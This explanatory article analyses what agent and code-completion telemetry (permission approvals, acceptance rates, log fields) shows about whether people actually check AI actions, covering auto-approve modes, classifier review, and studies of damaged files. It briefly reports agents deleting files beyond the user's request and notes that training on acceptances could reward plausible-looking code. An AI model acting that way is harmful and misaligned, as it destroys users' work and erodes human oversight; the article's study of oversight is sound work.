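# What usage records reveal about whether people check the actions of AI agents

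## What does a product record when a user approves an agent's action?

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. Coding agents are the most common kind on people's own computers. They run commands, change files, install software and sometimes send messages, and each of these steps is an agent action. Some actions do damage, so many products pause before the riskier ones and display a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse that one action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval this way.

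The same products keep telemetry, a record of how people use them that includes clicks, times and settings. A company can use telemetry to compute an approval rate (the share of permission prompts that users allow) or an acceptance rate (the share of displayed code suggestions that users insert into their code). Companies and researchers use such figures when they discuss how closely people supervise agents. They want to know about verification, which means that someone read an action or its result and judged whether it was correct and wanted. Verification happens in the user's head, so telemetry can capture it only through something the user does, usually a keypress.

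### From proposal to log entry

Suppose a developer has downloaded a Python project and asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to get it running. The model behind the agent cannot run anything itself, so it emits a structured request, called a tool call, for the shell tool to run `python3 setup.py`. The harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, checks the request against its rules. A rule may forbid the command, permit it, or require the harness to ask the user. Suppose no rule matches and the session is in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The harness then halts the agent and displays the command with a short list of answers.

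"Yes" allows this one command. "Yes, and don't ask again for …" also saves an allow rule, so later commands of the same class run without a new prompt. "No" refuses the command. The user can also dismiss the prompt without answering it.

When the developer presses "Yes", the harness runs the command with the developer's own privileges, displays the output and passes it back to the model, which may then propose another action. A session can include hundreds of these cycles.

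If the developer's organisation has switched on Claude Code's telemetry export, which is off by default, the harness now writes a log event. Leaving aside the time stamp and the identifiers for user, session and tool call, its main content is this:

```
event.name:  tool_decision
tool_name:   Bash
decision:    accept
source:      user_temporary
```

"Bash" is the name of the shell tool, and `user_temporary` is the label for a plain "Yes". When the command finishes, a `tool_result` event records the same tool-call identifier, whether the command succeeded, how long it ran and how large its output was. Neither event contains the command unless an administrator turns on another option. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, recommends these events as a per-user audit trail once the developer has attached each end user's identity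 to them. An auditor can then establish which account allowed a shell command and when, but not, at the default settings, which command it was. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the same `decision` and `source` fields for Cowork, an agent in the company's desktop app, so the scheme extends beyond the coding tool.

### Five things behind one "accept"

The entry above is evidence of verification only if the harness displayed the prompt and the user looked at it, read the text, understood what the command would do, and judged that effect against what they wanted. Each step can happen without the next, and the log contains the same "accept" wherever the sequence stopped.

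An "accept" entry doesn't always mean that a prompt was on the screen, because many of these entries come from rules and settings, as the next sections explain. Even when a prompt does appear, the user may not look at it. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches the session from one permission mode to another, but if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, it approves the plan. Someone who presses Shift+Tab out of habit then approves the plan, possibly without noticing that there was one. Anthropic advises users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Escape first.

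A user can read a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damaged or leaked users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. Anyone who programs can see that this command runs a file called `setup.py`, but not whether the file installs a library or deletes a directory. To find out, a user would have to open the script in an editor, and the permission log would not record that they had done so. A developer who wrote `setup.py` that morning, however, could press "Yes" at once and know exactly what they had allowed.

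Long commands can be just as opaque. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt contained a shell script that tested whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the substitution and searched the file for the result. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command for editing a file in place. A user who chose that option after looking at one replacement in one file would have allowed a whole class of later edits.

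Judging a command is different from understanding it, because a user can understand a command without comparing it with the request. In one case from the same study, an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In another, an agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. A deletion command is easy to understand, but a user would notice these mistakes only by comparing the command with the original instruction. Mismatches of this general kind, between the model's action and the user's intent, contributed to 130 of the study's 290 cases.

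A user may approve an action first and inspect the result afterwards (deferred verification). This can be sensible when the action changes a file under version control. An approval log records the same thing whether the user inspects the result later or never does.

### What 290 reports of damaged files add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from issue pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and the coding editor Cursor (37). Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to establish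 their categories. An AI agent then labelled the full set, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

The user's review was counted as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on auto-approve, a setting that runs actions without asking (popularly called "YOLO mode"). In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as `python3 setup.py`. These two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports carry both labels.

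These two groups fail at different points in the sequence. Where auto-approve was on, no prompt appeared, so users had nothing to overlook. The 80 reports are therefore not direct evidence of habituation, the fall in attention that follows repeated exposure to similar prompts. Zhong and colleagues do connect habituation with auto-approve. They conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, and explain that users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible and fits individual cases. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But a count of causes in damage reports cannot show how often fatigue leads to auto-approve, because it leaves out everyone who turned the setting on for some other reason, or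 turned it on and came to no harm.

People write public reports when something has gone wrong, so 80 out of 290 is not an estimate of the share of users who run agents unchecked, nor is 31 out of 290 an estimate of the share of prompts that tell the user too little. A developer who reads a prompt, spots a bad command and presses "No" has little to report. The study therefore cannot provide a catch rate, the share of known bad actions that users refuse. To measure that, a researcher needs to plant a known bad action, made harmless, among ordinary prompts.

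The study does establish that even an attentive user sometimes cannot give informed approval from the prompt alone. Another example is `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a project written in the language Rust. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key and alter the shell's configuration while the prompt displays an ordinary build command. Among the reports that made the user's awareness clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later. Public reports will overstate how often users notice, since unnoticed harm rarely gets reported, but these figures do suggest that users can detect harm from an action's results even when the command gave no sign of it.

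### Who or what made the decision

An analyst studying people's clicks must first remove the decisions that no person made. The current documentation for the main coding agents shows that this is partly possible and that the method differs by product.

Claude Code has the most detailed scheme. The `source` field on each decision takes one of six values. Four record the user's response: `user_temporary` for a "Yes", `user_permanent` for a "Yes" that also saves an allow rule, `user_reject` for a "No", and `user_abort` for a dismissed prompt. The value `hook` means that a script installed in the harness returned the decision. Anthropic uses `config` for everything else, including project settings, the user's saved rules, company policy, the active permission mode, permissions granted earlier in the same session, and inherently safe tools. The event does not record which of these applied. The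 value is also `config` when the permission request itself fails.

In an interactive Claude Code session, the log labels differ for a new click and a saved rule. The click that creates the rule is logged as `user_permanent`, and each later command that matches the rule is logged as `config`. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, or another program drives it through its software development kit, those later commands are also logged as `user_permanent`, so one click can produce many entries that look like a person's decisions. Even in interactive sessions, `user_temporary` covers both a one-time "Yes" and the choice to allow file edits or reads for the rest of the session.

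Any published approval rate depends on which log entries are counted, and the effect can be large. In a hypothetical interactive session with 100 tool calls, rules and settings allow 80. The other 20 produce prompts, and the user answers "Yes" to 14, answers "No" to 4 and dismisses 2. Dividing all "accept" entries, including the 80 for calls allowed automatically, by all entries gives 94%. Dividing the user's acceptances by the number of prompts gives 14/20, or 70%. This counts dismissals as rejections, as Claude Code does. Leaving them out gives 14/18, or 78%.

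Codex's log records approvals in less detail. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, its `codex.tool_decision` event records whether the action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from configuration or from the user. A separate counter, `approval.requested`, counts approval requests by outcome: approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied or aborted. It therefore distinguishes approval of a single action from approval for the session. The counter includes the name of the internal tool but not the command. OpenAI recommends Codex's logs to security teams, arguing that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened and leave teams to infer what the user intended. An approval entry helps them infer this if the user made the decision.

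Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, marks each tool call as `accept`, `reject`, `auto_accept` or `modify`. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists these values without defining them, so it is unclear whether a call that matches a saved rule counts as `accept` or `auto_accept`. Gemini CLI also attaches the active approval mode to every record and logs each change of mode with the time spent in it. An analyst can therefore at least exclude periods when users were not prompted for approval.

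Such periods are now normal in some products. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code by default starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or appear to follow hostile instructions. The `config` label covers the active permission mode, so it presumably includes the classifier's approvals, though Anthropic's definition does not mention them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, in its default preset, edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Users can also route those requests to a reviewer agent, and the Codex app then displays statuses such as "Approved" and "Denied" for decisions that no human made. Since March 2026, the Codex code has logged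 these decisions under a separate label, `automated_reviewer`.

Saved rules also accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions only widen what an agent may do without asking, and that there is no good way to narrow it. After a month of use, a user therefore sees a different set of prompts than on the first day, and a change in their approval rate may reflect the different prompts more than a change in the user. The section on interruptions covers how many people save such rules.

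### Edits that nobody accepted

File edits raise a related problem. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, the agent creates and changes files in the working folder without asking for approval. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards in their editor or with `git diff`, a command that lists what has changed. Claude Code also counts edit decisions. Anthropic describes this counter as rising when the user accepts or rejects an edit, but its `source` field can take the value `config`, so an edit allowed by a setting can count as accepted even though the user made no decision about it. A dashboard that ignores `source` will report that edit as approved code.

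GitHub Copilot both suggests code and runs agents. Its headline acceptance rate covers completions, the inline suggestions that a programmer takes or ignores, and excludes agent edits. A broader count of acceptances includes every built-in accept action, including use of the Copy button. Clicking Copy to examine a block of code elsewhere therefore counts as accepting it, but copying the same block with Ctrl+C does not.

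The line counts are easier to misread, because "lines suggested" leaves out agent edits and "lines added" includes them. If Copilot suggests 100 lines in a week, the programmer accepts 30 of them and an agent writes another 400, lines added total 430. Dividing that by lines suggested gives an apparent acceptance rate of 430%. If the agent wrote fewer lines, the ratio could stay below 100% and the error would be easy to miss. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* adds to the confusion by presenting lines added as a measure of how much code was "actually accepted and inserted", although GitHub's metrics reference describes agent-initiated changes as lines that agents add or delete automatically. The reference reports user-initiated and agent-initiated changes separately, so an analyst interested in what people accepted should start with that breakdown.

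### What the other signals record

Dwell time is the time between the display of a prompt or suggestion and the user's response. Claude Code can record something close to it, the wait for a permission decision, as a separate interval within each tool call, but this requires a tracing feature that is still in beta and off by default. The `duration_ms` field on the ordinary `tool_result` event measures only how long the command took to run. For Codex, SyFI TraceLab, a collection of agent traces at the University of Washington, can only estimate the wait by subtracting the command's running time from the total time of the call. It treats the remainder as an upper bound because starting the shell and scheduling the call also take time.

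An interruption is a user stopping the agent while it is working, though some of the interruptions in the logs are only dismissals of a pending prompt. Persistence is how much of an accepted suggestion or agent edit is still there after a set time. An analyst measures it by comparing two states of the code, so no single event contains it. For reverts, Codex counts uses of its undo function and Gemini CLI logs each rewind of a conversation. Neither count includes files that a developer restores by hand in another window.

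| Signal | What the log literally records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An action received permission, usually with a label for whether a user or a setting gave it | `tool_decision` in Claude Code and Codex; `decision` in Gemini CLI |
| Dwell time | The harness waited this long for a permission decision | `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` |
| Interruption | A user dismissed a prompt, an approval request ended in an abort, or an agent's run ended for a stated reason | `user_abort` in Claude Code; `abort` in Codex; `terminate_reason` in Gemini CLI |
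| Edit | A tool call ended in the decision "modify", or the user and the model each added or removed so many lines | `modify` and `user_added_lines` in Gemini CLI |
| Revert | Someone triggered the product's own undo or rewind function | `task.undo` in Codex; `gemini_cli.rewind` |

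## What did acceptance rates turn out to measure in code completion?

Before coding agents became common, most AI help with programming came as code completion, which predicts what a programmer is about to type. The editor shows the prediction as grey text after the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to insert it or dismisses it by pressing Escape or typing something else. The main studies of these keypresses date from 2022 to 2024 and involved much weaker models than today's, so their percentages are out of date. The studies remain useful because several compared the logs with other evidence, such as survey answers, test results and programmers' own descriptions of what they were doing. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly add evidence about how a product's design affects acceptance rates.

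### Acceptance and reported productivity

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked for the usage figures that best matched how productive programmers felt. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot in a free preview, and could match 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single productivity score.

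The average respondent's editor reached 13,085 points where a completion might have been appropriate. Copilot displayed 1,872 suggestions, and the respondent accepted 504 of them, or 27%. The researchers measured persistence by comparing each accepted suggestion with the code in the file 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds later. They counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if edits had changed less than a third of it.

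| Time after acceptance | Accepted suggestions still unchanged | Correlation with productivity score | Accepted suggestions mostly unchanged | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 | 86% | 0.07 |
| 120 seconds | 56% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 300 seconds | 51% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.04 |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 0.00 | 76% | 0.04 |

The acceptance rate correlated with the productivity score at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. That was higher than for any other measure in the study, but still weak. Acceptance accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score (0.24 squared).

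Ziegler and colleagues had not expected acceptance to do better than persistence. It did so partly because persistence, as a share of accepted suggestions, leaves out how often Copilot offered anything worth taking. Suppose one programmer accepts 2 suggestions out of 100 and keeps both, while another accepts 40 and rewrites 20 of them. Persistence is 100% for the first and 50% for the second, but Copilot has contributed far more to the second programmer's work. When the researchers instead divided the number of unchanged suggestions by the number displayed, the correlation rose to between 0.17 and 0.21, close to the figure for acceptance.

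They also proposed a more practical explanation: a suggestion the programmer has to rework can still be a good template, and may help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. A programmer who uses suggestions as templates will accept many, edit many and report being productive.

Neither explanation depends on whether the programmer read the suggestion before pressing Tab. The survey's twelve statements covered speed, satisfaction, learning and concentration, but not checking. A careful programmer and a careless one could both accept often and feel productive. Ziegler and colleagues gave the example of a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions. They used it to explain that acceptance does not cause productivity, but it also shows that acceptance is not evidence of supervision, because the log would contain many ordinary acceptances that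 nobody had decided on.

Later papers have sometimes overstated this result. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), for example, cites it as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity. A correlation of 0.24 is not strong, and Ziegler and colleagues stressed how much variation remained unexplained.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had completions from one of three models, some had a chat assistant and some had no AI help. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked. Acceptance rates tracked how helpful participants found the model, but did not reliably track how well participants performed. As in the GitHub study, the acceptance rate was a rough indicator of how much people liked the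 suggestions.

Ng, Fauzi and colleagues (2024) inferred much more from the acceptance rate. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development*, their report from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, describes a four-month pilot in which 70 developers used Copilot for their daily work and accepted 22% of its suggestions. Ng and colleagues took higher acceptance to indicate that users find the suggestions accurate, useful and reliable, and suggested that a large number of accepted lines could imply high-quality code, perhaps even code that follows best practices.

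That conclusion follows only if the developers checked the suggestions before accepting them and judged them correctly. The pilot gathered telemetry, survey answers and interviews but did not test the accepted code, and interviewees still felt strongly that Copilot's accuracy needed to improve. The number of accepted lines is even weaker evidence of quality, because it grows with use. TypeScript had by far the most accepted lines, about 48% of the total, mainly because it also had about 50% of the accepted suggestions.

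### Which suggestions enter the calculation

A suggestion can appear and disappear between two keystrokes, too quickly for the programmer to read it. Anyone calculating an acceptance rate has to decide whether to count such a suggestion as rejected.

*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reports on CodeCompose, Meta's code completion tool for its own developers. CodeCompose made 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 developers in nine programming languages, and the developers accepted 22% of them. The rates for individual languages ranged from 17% to 22%. Murali and colleagues counted only suggestions that had been on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to see and understand them.

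The threshold came from Google. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) used it in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, which reported that Google's developers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* that the 750-millisecond minimum applies only to rejections, so an accepted suggestion counts however briefly it was visible.

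Such details can change the acceptance rate considerably even when the developer's behavior is the same. Suppose an editor displays 100 suggestions. The developer accepts 20, including 5 that were visible for less than 750 milliseconds, and types past the other 80, of which 40 disappeared within 750 milliseconds. The plain acceptance rate is 20/100, or 20%. Meta's rule, taken literally, excludes all 45 of the short displays and gives 15/55, or 27%. Google's formula excludes only the 40 short displays that were not accepted and gives 20/60, or 33%.

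Meta's minimum display time is a sensible way to remove suggestions that nobody could have read, but it does not show that developers read the rest, since a suggestion can stay on the screen while the developer thinks about something else. The minimum is also the same for every length, although accepted suggestions in Google's 2022 figures averaged 21 characters for single lines and 73 for longer ones. An analyst interested in unread code would want to examine the fastest acceptances closely, but Meta's rule excludes them and Google's formula counts them as ordinary successes.

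### What programmers were doing when they pressed Tab

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with the same first author as *The RealHumanEval*, came closest to linking the log to what programmers were thinking. The study recruited 21 programmers through mailing lists at a large organisation. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each worked for up to about 20 minutes on one of eight set tasks, such as writing tests for a function or building a simple statistical model. Nineteen of the 21 worked in Python.

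Copilot's telemetry recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives. Mozannar and colleagues called the time between one event and the next a segment. As soon as each programmer finished the task, the researchers played back the screen recording one segment at a time and asked the programmer to label what they had been doing. The programmers labelled 3,137 segments, choosing from twelve states called CUPS (CodeRec User Programming States). The states included verifying a suggestion, writing new code, writing a comment to steer Copilot, and "Deferring Thought For Later", which meant accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it but planning to do so afterwards.

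The programmers accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions that Copilot displayed during the tasks. Individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%, and rates varied even more with what the programmers were doing. They accepted 70% or 80% of suggestions while verifying them (the paper gives both figures), 12% while thinking about new code to write, and 7% while writing it. When they were putting off thinking about a suggestion, they accepted 98%.

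The last figure is less striking than it looks, because the definition of the state already includes accepting the suggestion. The low figures are more informative. Programmers often kept typing while suggestions appeared and rejected them without stopping to verify them, so many rejections were not judgements about the code. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily indicate careful supervision, since a programmer who ignores every suggestion has a rate of zero.

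Programmers had practical reasons to postpone a check. Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey, and some people accepted them to read them with the editor's usual colour highlighting. Copilot also sometimes suggested a program one line at a time. In one of the paper's examples, an early line refers to a function called `cost()` that Copilot has not yet written. The programmer cannot judge that line until the function appears, and can reach the function by accepting the line and continuing. The length of the suggestions does not seem to explain the delay. Suggestions that programmers checked later averaged 76 characters and those they checked first averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

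Programmers seem to have carried out many of the checks they postponed. They later edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.53 if they had deferred the check, against 0.18 if they had verified the suggestion first. In 53% of deferrals, the next thing the programmer did was verify. The usual telemetry measure of verification time leaves out this later checking because it stops when the programmer presses Tab. By that measure, programmers spent a mean of 3.25 seconds and a median of 2.0 seconds on each deferred suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues added the checking done after acceptance, the mean rose to 15.21 seconds and the median to 6.5 seconds. Programmers also rechecked 19% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting, which raised the mean for suggestions verified first from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

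Verification was the largest single activity in the sessions, taking up 22% of the average programmer's time. An analyst who had only the log and assumed that programmers who quickly pressed Tab didn't check the suggestion would have missed much of this verification.

However, the study cannot show how often people accept code and never check it. The list had a label for accepting code now and planning to verify it later, but none for accepting it with no such plan. Programmers could type in their own label, but did so only three times in the study. In the 47% of deferrals where verification did not follow immediately, programmers may or may not have returned to the code later.

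The sample is also small. Programmers used the deferral label for only 61 segments, so at most about one in six of the accepted suggestions was deferred. Some of the 21 programmers must have contributed several of these segments, so the habits of a few could have shaped the result. The tasks were short exercises with no later consequences, which may have made people less careful than usual, although being on a video call with researchers may have made them more careful. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is large enough to suggest that deferral is a real and distinct behaviour, but the exact times and percentages can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

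Mozannar and colleagues concluded that deferral inflates acceptance rates. They recommended also measuring how much accepted code survives after a set time, such as ten minutes (see the section on edits and reverts). Later researchers have logged different kinds of acceptance separately. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) distinguishes acceptance without changes from acceptance followed immediately by an edit or deletion, and adds deliberately wrong suggestions to see whether users accept them.

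In code completion, waiting to check a suggestion until after accepting it usually does little harm, because the code does nothing until someone runs the program. A shell command, however, may have deleted files by the time the user looks at the result.

### Raising the rate by showing less

A company chooses which suggestions its product displays, so it can raise the acceptance rate without improving the code or changing how closely people read it.

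*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a completion plugin used at a research centre. The study added a filter that predicted whether the developer would accept a suggestion before the language model generated one. The filter used signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but did not use the code. If the predicted chance of acceptance was 10% or less, the plugin did not request a suggestion. The language model stayed the same.

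Before the change, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%. The rate nearly doubled, but the number of accepted suggestions grew by only 59. Dividing the later acceptances by all 2,190 requests, including the blocked ones, gives 22.2%.

The filter alone cannot explain the whole increase. If it had operated during the first period, blocking the same 35% of requests and never a suggestion that a developer would have accepted, the rate would have been about 28%. The study cannot identify what caused the rest of the increase. Only nine people used the plugin regularly, and it compared two successive periods without random assignment, so the developers may have had different tasks or become used to the tool.

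Cursor built the same kind of selection into its model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab, its completion model, on users' acceptances and rejections. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher average score. In the authors' simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and displaying nothing scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the user will accept, the expected score for displaying a suggestion is

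0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The actual scoring is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they did not want. This helps users concentrate, but it is not evidence that they examined the suggestions more or less closely. The training signal is the keypress, so a suggestion accepted unread scores the same as one the user studied before accepting. If some users accept whatever looks plausible, this method will reward plausible-looking code along with correct code.

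This kind of selection probably affected the earlier figures too. Jackson and colleagues report that in 2022 a programmer named Parth Thakkar found a filter inside GitHub Copilot that skipped a suggestion when a score fell below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. One of its eleven inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub warned that a company could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the two parts in turn. Suppose a programmer accepts 3 suggestions out of 10. Splitting them turns the 3 acceptances into 6 but leaves 7 rejections, because a programmer who rejects the first half never sees the second. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the programmer receives the same code. GitHub later ran into a similar problem. Its engineers explain in *The road to better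 completions* that they had originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also track how many accepted characters remain in the code.

Even the way an editor displays a suggestion can change the acceptance rate. Tabachnyk and colleagues reused recent predictions so that completions appeared faster and stayed the same as the developer typed along with them, and acceptance rose by 17%. In a randomised test of a related tool, which edits existing code on request, they marked the changed words more precisely and labelled moved lines as moved. Review time fell by 7% and acceptance rose by 2.2%. The clearer display may have let developers check the same code in less time, or it may have made the edits look simpler and encouraged developers to check them less closely. Either effect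 would raise acceptance and shorten review time.

Google's overall figures are ambiguous in the same way over a longer period. Its single-line acceptance rate was 25% in 2022. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later reported an acceptance rate of 37%, and by March 2025 the rate had reached 45%. It probably rose mainly because the models improved greatly, but Google also changed how and when suggestions appeared. Developers may also have become more trusting, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how much that contributed.

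The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the tool. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a model to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared, using the developer's history, the project's history and the editor version, but nothing about the suggestion itself. It predicted 92% of decisions correctly on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would get half right. The most important predictors were the developer's past acceptance rate and the editor version, which at this company roughly tracked the version of the AI model generating the suggestions. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

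These results don't show that the developers ignored what was on the screen. The logs contained no measure of how well a suggestion matched the developer's intention, which Jiang and colleagues consider the most important factor in acceptance. A developer with a high past acceptance rate may also work on routine code that the model usually gets right. But if a developer's history predicts the next acceptance this well, a difference between two people's rates may reflect their habits and projects, and is poor evidence that one checks more carefully than the other.

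## Does a 97% approval rate show that users are not reading?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%, but reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users are "clicking through reflexively" instead of reviewing each command, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This reading supported a change announced in the same post, which was to start new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in auto mode, where a classifier does the reviewing. Anthropic also had other evidence, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (see the section on planted actions), but others use the approval rate alone.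 *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how programmers handle permission requests, cites the 93% as a report of approval fatigue.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are not reading. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only the bad ones will approve 97% of them if 97% are fine, while a user who approves everything unread will have an approval rate of 100%.

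### What a 3% rejection rate allows

A small model makes the gap easier to see. It uses four quantities:

- *v* is the share of prompts that the user reads.
- *b* is the share of prompts that a reader ought to refuse.
- *d* is the chance that a reader refuses such a prompt.
- *f* is the chance that a reader refuses an acceptable prompt.

Assume that people who don't read a prompt always approve it, and that bad prompts are as common among the prompts people read as among the rest. All rejections then come from readers, who refuse a fraction *d* of the bad prompts and a fraction *f* of the acceptable ones. The rejection rate is

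*r* = *v*[*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

For perfect readers, who refuse every bad prompt (*d* = 1) and no acceptable one (*f* = 0), this reduces to *r* = *vb*. Any values of *v* and *b* whose product is 0.03 fit Anthropic's August figure.

| Prompts read (*v*) | Prompts a reader ought to refuse (*b*) | Rejection rate (*r*) | Approved prompts that the user had read | Bad actions approved, per 100 prompts |
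|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 28% | 7 |
| 6% | 50% | 3% | 3% | 47 |

The bottom row only illustrates the arithmetic, since it is implausible that half of Claude Code's prompts are bad. The approval rate is the same in every row, so it cannot show which row is correct.

Two things do follow from the rate. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of *d* and *f*, so it can't exceed 1, and therefore *v* ≥ *r*. A rejection rate of 3% means that users read at least 3% of prompts. The share of approved prompts that someone had read also follows. Readers see a share *v* of all prompts and make all the rejections, so prompts that were both read and approved make up *v* − *r* of the total. Approved prompts make up 1 − *r*. Hence

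P(read | approved) = (*v* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

The share of approved prompts that users read is 0.97/0.97, or 100%, when *v* is 100%. It falls to 0.27/0.97, or 28%, when *v* is 30%, to 0.03/0.97, or 3%, when *v* is 6%, and to zero when *v* is at its minimum of 3%. So a 97% approval rate is compatible with users having read all of the prompts they approved, or none of them.

Even the minimum holds only if users who don't read a prompt approve it. A user might instead dismiss a prompt unread to get back to typing. If Anthropic's 3% includes such dismissals, users could have read less than 3% of prompts.

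Users can also read every prompt, judge some of them wrongly, and still approve 97%. If 6% of prompts are bad and users recognise only half of those, they reject 3% of all prompts. They also reject about 3% if only 1% of prompts are bad and they refuse all of those, plus about 2% of the acceptable ones because they would have done the job differently.

The rate is more informative when an analyst has a separate estimate of *b*. Since *r* is at least *vbd*, the catch rate *vd* is at most *r*/*b*. If an audit found that 10% of prompts were bad, a 3% rejection rate would mean that users caught at most 30% of the bad ones, a poor result. If the audit found that 3% or fewer were bad, the limit would be 100% or higher, so it would not rule out any catch rate.

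There are reasons to think that *b* is low. Anthropic describes most prompts as probably safe. It also reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. If each of those sessions had one block and the average session had 50 actions, the classifier blocked 0.2% of actions. This is only a rough guide to *b*, because the classifier looks for danger, while a user might also refuse a harmless command that wastes time. Still, if *b* is anywhere near 0.2%, the approval rate could be 97% whether users caught every bad action or none.

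People probably read prompts for harmful actions more often than prompts for harmless ones. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. A user might glance at 100 prompts, read only the 6 that look risky and refuse 3 of those. If the other 94 were harmless, this user has read 3% of the prompts they approved and has approved nothing harmful. Anthropic would be right that such a person doesn't review each command, but the prompts would still be working. This strategy fails when a dangerous command looks routine, as `cargo build` did in the example from Zhong and colleagues.

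### The rise from 93% to 97%

The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between March and August, but this does not by itself show that users were reading a smaller share of prompts. If the prompts and the readers' judgement had stayed the same, that share would have fallen to three-sevenths of what it was. But the rejection rate could also have fallen because the model proposed fewer bad commands, or because the mix of users who still see prompts changed. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the dates behind its figure, or explains how it treats dismissals.

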